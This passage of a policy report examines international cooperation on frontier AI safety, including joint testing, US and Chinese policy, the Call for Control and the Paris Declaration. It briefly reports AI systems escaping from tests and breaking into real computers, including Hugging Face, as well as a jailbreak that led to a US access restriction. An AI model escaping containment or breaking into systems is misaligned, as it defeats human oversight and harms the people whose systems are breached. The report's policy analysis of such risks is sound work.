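Drug regulators share paperwork and analysis more readily than decisions. In 2000, the United States, the EU and Japan agreed on a common format for drug applications, the Common Technical Document. Four of its five parts are common to all regions, and the fifth contains whatever local law requires. A company still applies to each regulator but can write most of the application once. AI authorities could use the same design for safety reports, with a shared core and a short local section. The EU's section might cover manipulation, for example.

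Regulators can go further and review products together. In Project Orbis, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began in 2019, regulators in several countries examine the same cancer drug at about the same time. They discuss their findings but decide separately. After the first review, the United States, Australia and Canada granted approval on the same day. Through the Access Consortium, regulators in Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom share the work of reviewing an application. One might assess the manufacturing data and another the clinical trials, and each then makes its own decision using all the assessments.

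The United States and the EU accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but this took 21 years. They signed an agreement in 1998, but its section on drug factories never became fully operational. In 2012 Congress explicitly authorised the FDA to rely on inspections by foreign authorities that it judged capable. From 2014 FDA staff observed audits in which officials from some EU member states checked the inspectorate of another. The FDA recognised the inspectorates country by country, starting with eight in November 2017 and reaching all 28 by July 2019. Each side can still inspect a factory itself.

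### Does frontier AI meet the same conditions?

In both industries, authorities relied on others they considered competent, and they could check the others' work and refuse to accept it. The products normally stayed the same after approval, and the authorities largely agreed on how to test them.

Some institutes are probably competent enough for others to rely on in some subjects. UK AISI and CAISI have both tested unreleased models. Canada's institute has no documented model runs in the Network's joint exercises, so there is little public evidence to judge its testing by. The FDA's approach would suit these differences because an authority could accept results from one institute at a time, and for some kinds of test, such as hacking, before others.

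European drug inspectorates audit one another, but Network members have no public programme for doing so. The closest they have come is the pilot exercise, in which three institutes checked one another's work. Two institutes could audit a third by redoing part of its work on an older model, because less of the information would still be commercially sensitive.

The right to reject another body's findings gives an AI safety institute less power than it gives an aviation regulator. EASA could keep the 737 MAX out of service until Boeing satisfied it. If UK AISI doubted a reassuring result from CAISI on an unreleased model, it could disregard the result but would need the developer's cooperation to repeat the test. The EU AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand access to models on the European market.

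Changes after release are a greater obstacle. An aircraft manufacturer needs approval for a major design change, but an AI developer can retrain a model, adjust its safeguards or give it new tools without asking an authority. The three state laws require a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version, but each developer's framework sets the criteria for what counts. Even a small change can make an old test misleading. For example, if a new tool lets a model run programs it could previously only write, its hacking score may no longer apply.

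An institute that shares a test result should therefore state which version of the model it tested and with which safeguards and tools. Partners should treat the result as out of date when any of these changes in a way that could affect the score. With a closed model, they would depend on the developer to tell them about such changes, because outsiders often cannot see them.

Testing methods are also unsettled. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and called for evaluation evidence that is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable". The Network's pilot showed that an authority may accept an incorrect score if it does not also see the test settings and full records.

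A regulator can more easily accept another's alarming results than its reassuring ones. If an institute shows that a model can break into a well-defended network, a partner can check the record or repeat the attack. If the institute finds nothing, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw it out. Authorities could agree now to investigate whenever a partner sends a well-documented warning, but still run some of their own tests before accepting that a model is safe.

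Joint review, as with medicines, seems the best model for frontier AI at present. A developer would submit one file, and several institutes would divide the tests and each draw its own conclusions. Institutes with no power to approve anything could also take part. But developers would have less reason to join than drug companies, which profit from faster review because they cannot sell a medicine until regulators approve it. A frontier developer would mainly benefit from fewer duplicate requests, which may not persuade it to delay a release until several institutes finish their work.

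## Will the United States and China take part?

The United States and China both take part in some international work on AI safety, but neither has accepted outside limits on its own developers. The United States belongs to the Network and uses it mainly for work on measurement. China is outside the Network and puts more effort into the United Nations and a new organisation it proposed. In 2026 the two governments agreed to talk to each other about AI risks.

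Other countries cannot make up for the absence of the United States and China. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, according to figures from a UN scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. Nearly all frontier developers are based in one of the two countries. Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that private companies make most of the important decisions about AI, largely out of public view. An institute in another country learns about an unreleased model only if the company agrees, and for an American company the US government may also have to agree.

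Most leading American models are closed, so foreign testers need permission to examine them. Chinese developers release almost all their models openly, but foreign institutes would still need China's cooperation to test them before release, or to learn about training methods and incidents inside the companies.

### American policy on cooperation

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* traces this position to the AI Action Plan, in which the administration complained of "burdensome regulations" and made countering Chinese influence in international bodies a goal. According to CSIS, the administration would rather set standards by getting other countries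 to adopt American technology.

CAISI's work in the Network fits this approach. In February 2026 NIST promised that the centre would keep advocating there "for U.S. interests" and for high-quality measurement science. Other members can benefit from good measurement whatever the motive, but these aims do not require CAISI to share its findings. It also did not join the third joint test.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the US executive order of June 2026, provides for developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to anyone else, including "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities,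 so a model whose main danger was biological might not qualify.

The order does not mention allied institutes. A developer could propose UK AISI as a trusted partner, but the stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, not to get a second opinion on the model.

Later that month the United States and 34 partners signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. The signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and want easier cross-border investment. They do not mention dangerous capabilities, incidents or safety institutes. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean considers the group the best-placed of its kind but reports criticism that it is non-binding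 and centred on the United States. Pax Silica also leaves out Canada, a member of the Network.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump repeated his opposition to global AI regulation, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But the United States remains in the Network, and a White House adviser spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. Washington seems willing to join voluntary technical work that spreads American methods, but not anything that could constrain American companies.

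### What happened when Washington restricted two models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using that model or the more capable Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to the University of Surrey's announcement of a paper on the episode.

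The government was concerned about a jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. As Anthropic described it, the order had no exception for allied governments, so it would have shut out those British testers too.

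Businesses had little time to prepare. SC Media UK reported that Legion, a legal AI start-up, went to court on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access. A lawyer told the publication that export controls on goods such as chips generally set out the restrictions in advance.

Commerce allowed some approved organisations to use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases future models. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Commerce kept the right to restore the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. But two weeks later, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American users, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

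Foreign testers had more trouble getting access to American models in September. ITPro reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only days before. The White House then asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

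The administration had reversed this request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's AI minister confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access.

Britain therefore regained access within weeks, but it has the best-funded institute and a long testing relationship with the United States. A smaller member of the Network would have less to offer in return for access. The University of Surrey's paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. These guarantees would have to cover emergencies, because the United States is most likely to cut off access when it thinks a model is dangerous, which is when other governments most need to know what the model can do.

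Restrictions may also push other countries towards Chinese models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that governments worried about losing access have more reason to choose open-weight models. It gives the example of Singapore, whose national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Nobody abroad can switch off a downloaded model, which also means that nobody can recall it if testers later find a serious danger.

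### China's position

China has a regulator, the Cyberspace Administration; an association of research institutions; and a think tank under the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. In July 2026 the academy launched an initiative in Geneva that called on organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks. China is outside the Network, but this proposal is close to the argument for it.

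Chinese officials want the United Nations to be the main place for governing AI. According to CSIS, they warned in 2025 against letting it become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". The UN's Global Dialogue brought all 193 member states together for the first time in July 2026, but has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027. In consultations before the July session, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments may therefore find China's offer of technology and training more appealing than an invitation to test frontier models.

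Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to Tanner and colleagues. The organisation will probably be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation, so safety may be a small part of its work.

Sceptics think each government favours the arrangements that suit its own industry. CSIS argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees UN processes as a way to weaken American leadership and win influence in developing countries. RUSI reads the Anthropic order partly as a demonstration of Washington's power over its AI companies, and warns that the government can also command what a company offers voluntarily.

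Chatham House doubts that either country would accept an enforceable agreement. The United States can regulate its companies at home and has no incentive to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The think tank expects serious coordination only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than working together.

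These are good reasons to doubt a treaty, but weaker reasons to doubt voluntary exchanges. A government can join for prestige and still contribute something useful. Sharing information it would rather keep private, such as an embarrassing test result or a prompt warning about an incident at one of its own companies, would be better evidence of its intentions than joining.

### What the two governments have agreed

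MacCarthy and Schonander call the April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview the turning point that led to the current talks, because the model could find unknown software flaws and no Chinese institution had access to it. Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In May, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. They met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

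Much of what the public knows about the results comes from officials on one side.

| Date | What they reportedly agreed | Who announced or confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both leaders (President Biden for the US) |
| May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Both governments |
| May 2026 | Best practices to keep AI models from non-state groups | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
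| September 2026 | A channel for AI safety incidents | The White House |
| November 2026 | Some guardrails for AI | Trump, without details |
| November 2026 | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, in a television interview |

The September announcement is the most relevant to sharing information. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A channel is useful only if each government knows about incidents at its own companies. China already requires developers to report incidents, and The Straits Times reported that Trump's AI task force told American developers on 9 October that they must do the same.

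The understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions has the weakest basis. Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that someone supervises a system that chooses its own targets.

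The United States and China continued to compete while holding talks on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Washington tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

Experts disagree about what the dialogue should try to achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to produce some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much to expect of two governments that barely trust each other. They propose regular talks between technical experts about cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure, with export controls and access to American models off the agenda. Neither side would have to make concessions in return for the other's actions.

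The United States and China each had their own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons when they made their 2024 statement. When each country acts for its own reasons, neither has to check whether the other has kept a bargain. But neither would slow down if it thought the other would race ahead.

An earlier attempt, in Geneva in May 2024, failed for practical reasons. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that both delegations include senior officials as well as people who understand the technology.

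### Could cooperation help a rival?

Safety research can also be useful to a competitor. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four dangers:

- Joint research might make AI more capable everywhere.
- It might help one country catch up with the other.
- It might reveal other national secrets. To study how AI could attack a power grid, for example, researchers may need to know the grid's weak points.
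- A partner might misuse shared computers or hide a backdoor in shared software.

The researchers then considered how far these dangers apply to four areas of work.

| Area | More capable AI, or help for a rival | Secrets and sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a training run used | Low for most methods | Inspectors might see a data centre's security; a backdoor could fake compliance |
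| Protocols: agreed procedures and definitions | Low, because they record what both sides already know | Low if they avoid sensitive topics, though states may try to bend standards in their favour |
| Infrastructure: shared software and computers | Possible, because the same tools can support other AI research | Low for general testing software; higher for shared computing power |
| Evaluations | Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance can also improve it | High for hacking tests; low for tests of bias or false statements |

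They judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, without ruling out the other two. Evaluations are harder because a method for testing models can also improve their performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" helped testers find out what models could do, but it also made the models perform better for anyone who used the prompt.

Verification is safer because it can confirm a claim without revealing much else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over one another's territory with sensors limited to an agreed resolution. A similar method for AI might confirm the size of a training run without exposing the model, and so avoid the inspections that Chatham House expects China to refuse. But the technology is at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing it in the open and paying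 people who find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide.

Sometimes a country gains by giving safety technology away. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both sides wanted to avoid an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

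These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and they cover only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits. Some work may be safe to share partly because it contains little that is new. Protocols, for example, mostly record existing knowledge. But a common definition of an AI incident could still make a warning from the other country much easier to understand.

### What the two countries could still share

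Scientists from both countries already work together. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

In May 2026 Singapore hosted a meeting of scientists to set priorities for safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting consensus, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

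The table below rates some of the priorities agreed in Singapore on Bucknall and colleagues' four dangers. The ratings are rough because the dangers would depend on the details of each project.

| Priority | What the United States and China could share | What each would probably keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Filters that remove abuse material from training data; ways to detect generated images | Little |
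| Open-weight models | Methods for removing dangerous knowledge; ways to trace harmful models | Techniques for retraining a model to cause harm |
| Cyberattacks | Reports of serious incidents; software fixes | Difficult hacking tests and unfixed flaws |
| Biological weapons | Standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA | Detailed studies of how much a model helps an attacker |
| Loss of control | Ways to tell when a model knows it is being tested; definitions of unacceptable behaviour | Access to unreleased models |

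Safety research on open-weight models is a particularly good candidate for cooperation. China develops many of these models and people everywhere use them, so both countries would benefit if dangerous knowledge removed from a model were harder to restore after release. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that American officials would undermine this work if they used it to press China to stop releasing models openly.

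Allies can still share the most sensitive findings. UK AISI and CAISI have tested unreleased models together, and sharing a test of hacking ability is less risky between them than between Washington and Beijing. The events of September suggest that even this exchange needs written terms, including how soon allied testers get access after the US government finishes its own review.

The United States and China can test some of each other's models without an agreement. CAISI already evaluates Chinese open-weight models, and Chinese researchers can evaluate American ones. If each side published its methods, the other could repeat the tests and dispute the results without handing over anything secret.

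## Is a new international body needed, or a stronger network?

A larger and better-funded Network could do much of what governments now want from an international AI body, such as making tests comparable, writing standards and training smaller institutes. It could not check whether developers kept to an agreed limit, because no limit has been agreed and most of its members have little power over the companies. A new body could not do this either unless the United States and China allowed it to inspect.

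### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal on 21 September 2026, after a summer in which AI systems had escaped from tests and broken into real computers. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
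- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The Call is a political statement with no legal force, deadline or budget, and it leaves the thresholds undefined. It asks companies for mandatory testing, although only a government can make testing compulsory. The EU already has a law it could use for this, but few of the other signatories do.

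Leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed the Call when it came out. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21 a day later, and *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) put it at more than 30 by 13 October. On 2 November, *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026) reported about 30, so few countries seem to have joined after the first few weeks.

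The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call by 22 September. It therefore began without the government of any country where the largest frontier developers have their headquarters.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 politicians, company leaders and researchers, some of them by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies as signatories of the resulting declaration. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine of each. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The nine companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but the Japanese developer Sakana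 AI was no longer listed.

Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

The signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. They named the Network as one of the groups that could make evaluation methods and results easier to compare. The framework would return these specific dangers to a common agenda, after the Network's published work largely dropped them.

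They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. A repository would save other institutes work, although test questions would often have to stay private to keep them out of models' training data. The Declaration leaves open who decides which findings are sensitive. If each company decides for itself, the least flattering results may never be published.

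Developers made two main promises. They will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could probably satisfy by carrying on as before. They will also build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The second promise is more demanding, because many legal duties begin only at release, but it cannot cover open-weight models that other people have already downloaded.

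On early warning, the signatories want to share information about serious incidents and "material precursor signals of serious harm". Such signals are close to what the OECD calls hazards, and would probably include the alert that OpenAI received weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. But the signatories committed only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They did not name an office to receive warnings or set a deadline for sending them.

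The Declaration is not legally binding and has no penalties. It refers to strict compliance with safety standards, but national authorities set or recognise those standards, so a developer's legal duties still depend on where it operates. The French safety centre CeSIA said the agreement lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk.

Little had followed by early December, although less than four weeks had passed. There was no public sign of the repository or a new alert system. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed that UK AISI and AI Norway, a national hub for AI, would share good practice in testing. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations and does not mention the Paris meeting, so the two governments might have made the agreement without that meeting.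 They plan a more specific memorandum, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026). Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, as Nordic Defence Sector reported in *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

The Network's members are divided between the two texts. Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore signed the Call at its launch, and Canada, Britain, France and Japan signed the Declaration. South Korea and the United States are on neither list. One possible reason is that the Call raises the idea of a new institution, while the Declaration mostly builds on existing ones.

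The table sets out five jobs that an international body might do.

| Job | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | The Network in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Wants every region to have scientific capacity | Standard format for findings; public repository | Reports on joint tests, but no overall assessment of risk |
| Setting standards | Governments to coordinate; a new institution might set them | Common evaluation framework | Guidance on automated tests |
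| Verifying compliance | A new institution might "enable verification" | National authorities and independent evaluators | None |
| Giving access to expertise | Wants access for countries in all regions | Wants methods to be more accessible | Joint tests, with unequal roles |
| Convening in a crisis | A new institution might call states together | Rapid alerts; a possible cooperation mechanism | No published procedure |

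### Assessing evidence: two scientific groups

Governments already have two international groups that assess research on AI. One produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, about 100 experts contribute, and UK AISI provides the secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and does not recommend policies.

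The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members have a wider brief, which includes the benefits of AI and its effects on society. The panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the panel found no robust way to evaluate autonomous agents and described harms such as AI-generated child abuse material and the environmental cost of data centres. It also counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary.

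The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel duplicate some work, because both review research on what models can do and how well tests measure it. The waste is probably small, since reviewing published studies costs far less than testing frontier models, and each reaches people the other may not. The report is closer to the institutes and their technical staff, while the UN panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, which matters to countries outside the Network.

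The two groups could be a useful check on each other, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks because both rely largely on the same published studies, many of which come from AI companies. If a company keeps a worrying result secret, both groups will miss it. They would learn more from each other if they separately answered a few of the same questions, gave their confidence in each answer and explained any differences. One such question could be how much current models help a beginner make a biological weapon.

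People who want a scientific body for AI often point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. The IPCC does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists assess the published literature, and government delegates approve the summary line by line. That makes it hard for a government to reject the findings later, but a full assessment takes five to seven years. An AI assessment of that length finishing in 2026 could have begun before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.

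A more immediate problem for the UN panel is that, according to *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), its findings have no formal route into the UN's negotiations on AI. Finlay and her co-author Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, want the UN to create one before governments meet again in May 2027. This would cost much less than a third scientific group. The Network could help by giving both existing groups its test results in the standard format that the Paris signatories have promised.

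### Setting standards, and the case for a distributed system

The Network can write technical standards now, and its ten members can agree faster than the UN's 193. But countries outside the Network had no say in its guidance, and some may not want to adopt it.

The July dialogue in Geneva produced a proposal that falls between the two. Under a "Dialogue of Dialogues", smaller groups of countries would work on particular problems and the UN would connect their efforts without becoming a regulator. Costa Rica suggested a modest target for 2027, which it called "minimum viable interoperability". Countries would agree on:

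- terminology
- comparable categories of risk
- consistent documentation
- incident reports that different systems can read
- methods for testing models in several languages

Chatham House considers these measures achievable because they are technical and not overtly political. Common tests would also let developers in poorer countries show that they comply with several sets of rules without paying for separate certification under each. But Chatham House warns that the dialogue could add to the fragmentation if it is badly managed, and that it cannot constrain the United States or China.

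Komaitis supports the Call's requests for testing and common standards but doubts the need for a new central institution. He argues that the internet grew worldwide without one. The Internet Engineering Task Force develops technical standards, regional registries coordinate the numbers that identify devices, and ICANN coordinates domain names, but none of them runs the internet. AI expertise could be spread out similarly, so that a researcher in Nairobi can find a problem with language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses.

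In his version, countries would build their own expertise and connect it through common standards, secure ways to share sensitive information, accreditation of institutes and controlled access to models. He sees the emerging network of AI institutes as an important part of this system. Each country should be able to judge how AI will work in its own conditions, but not every country would need a laboratory that could test frontier models.

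The comparison with the internet is weak on enforcement. Network operators who ignore the internet's technical standards can't connect with everyone else, so operators largely comply without being forced to. An AI developer can ignore a safety standard and still sell its model, and may reach the market sooner by doing so. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was. He is persuasive in offering the internet as a lesson in building expertise, but a distributed system would still need governments to make companies grant access.

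### Three proposals from AI companies

In the summer of 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. All three wanted independent outsiders to test models before release. They wanted a single American-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*.

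| | Model for the body | How it would get companies to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | An international forum would use access to models and markets as leverage |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body | Industry would pay and government would supervise, starting with voluntary reviews |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The FAA, the American aviation regulator | A federal agency could block a release |

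Only Altman's plan is built around an international body. Access to leading models is a strong incentive because few countries can build their own, but whoever controlled that access would have great power. When a US order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, allied governments and foreign businesses had no vote. A forum that used access as leverage would need rules on who could cut a country off and a way for that country to appeal.

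Hassabis's plan would be the quickest to start, since companies could begin voluntary reviews without a new law, but it is also the easiest for a company to leave. Amodei's plan would give an agency the power to stop a dangerous release, but the agency would answer only to the United States. Other governments would have to trust its decisions or repeat its tests, much as European regulators did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

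Critics of the three plans fear regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can afford lawyers and security teams to deal with certification, and smaller rivals may not be able to. This objection is less serious if the rules apply only to the most powerful models, as all three plans proposed, because few start-ups can afford to train one. It is more serious for open-weight developers, who cannot restrict access after release and so could not follow a rule that relies on doing so.

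### Verifying compliance

The IAEA has less power than many people who invoke it seem to assume. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check these declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot impose a punishment itself.

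The five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily. An AI inspectorate with the same rules would therefore mainly inspect countries without frontier developers. A useful one would need far more cooperation from the United States and China than the IAEA has ever had.

Nuclear material is also easier to check than AI. It is scarce, hard to produce and measurable by weight, and the agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. AI inspectors could count chips and perhaps confirm the size of a training run. But the computing needed for a given ability falls as methods improve, so a limit that was safe one year could be too high the next, and someone could send a copy of a finished model out of a data centre over the internet.

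An inspectorate also needs rules to check compliance against. In 2025 a group of AI experts and public figures called for international "red lines". According to Gizmodo, they wanted a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders could audit, and an independent body to oversee both. They gave examples of prohibitions but left the choice to governments, which they hoped would reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration contains a list of prohibitions.

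Governments need not wait for a treaty before they set up an AI body. The IAEA opened in 1957, thirteen years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. It used the time to develop inspections on a smaller scale, so it had methods and trained staff when countries accepted wider checks. An AI body could likewise start by testing ways to verify computing use at data centres whose owners volunteer.

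An AI body could be less intrusive if it were modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that sets aviation standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines but does not inspect the airlines itself. The AI body would audit national institutes and regulators and would never need to see a model's weights. The Network could begin without a treaty if its members agreed to audit one another. These audits would show which institutes do reliable work, but they would reveal little about a developer whose government had chosen not to check it.

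### Giving countries access to expertise

Governments understandably put capacity-building ahead of safety in the consultations before the July dialogue. Most countries have no frontier developer or safety institute, and their governments more often have to decide whether to buy an AI system than whether to stop one.

The two priorities are partly compatible. A health ministry needs to test a chatbot in its own language to tell whether it is useful and whether it is safe. The leaders who signed the Call seem to have understood this, since they asked for access to expertise and trusted evaluation in the same sentence as common standards. A body that only warned about frontier models would probably attract fewer members than one that also trained its members' staff.

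A UN body would have the advantage of wider participation. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora put participation in the dialogue at 170 countries, seventeen times the Network's membership. They want a trust fund, like the one that supports the IPCC, to pay for poorer countries to take part. They also propose a few cross-border regulatory sandboxes, similar to what financial regulators already do, in which regulators from different countries would try out new AI products together under supervision.

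The Network's advantage is that its members know how to run the tests, so a fund could pay them to train others without hiring new technical staff. The Network would have to give newcomers more to do than translate and review results, which is mainly what even some current members have done in its joint exercises.

Another model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which does not regulate or inspect anyone. Twelve countries founded it in 1954 to build accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Its members now pay roughly in proportion to national income, their scientists share the machines, and the laboratory publishes its results.

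A shared laboratory would suit some AI safety work well, especially research on open-weight models. It would not put its members on equal terms with the companies. CERN's annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs, and Anthropic spent about three times that on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 alone. CERN's physicists control their own accelerators, but a shared AI laboratory would need the developer's permission to test a closed model. It also could not publish everything, because some methods for finding software flaws would help attackers.

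### How middle powers could pool resources

Countries with some money and expertise but no leading developer are often called middle powers. They could start to share resources without waiting for a UN agreement or a new laboratory. Chatham House suggests "compute coalitions", in which countries combine computing power, infrastructure and expertise to depend less on the United States and China. It gives three examples:

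- The EU has an AI Continent Action Plan.
- Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners.
- An African "AI factory" initiative develops models in African languages and prices its services in local currencies.

These projects are mainly about building and using AI, so they serve the governments' first priority better than they address worries about frontier risks. They could do more for safety if the partners reserved some computing time for testing, starting with open-weight models. An institute without its own hardware could then test these models itself, and the companies that made them could not revoke its access to them.

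For closed models, middle powers have more influence as customers than as owners of computers. A small country alone has little to bargain with. A group that included the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan could jointly ask for the same testing access before a model went on sale in any of them. A company could still refuse or delay its launch, but it would give up a large part of the world market. The EU already has the legal power to require information and access, so it would be best placed to make the request a condition.

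Chatham House thinks Britain is well placed to organise middle powers. Britain has a strong research base, talks to Washington and Beijing, belongs to the American-led Pax Silica group, and has links with many poorer countries through the Commonwealth. However, its planned limits on sharing cyber information would exclude some of the countries it might want to organise.

### Convening in a crisis, and Britain's G20 presidency

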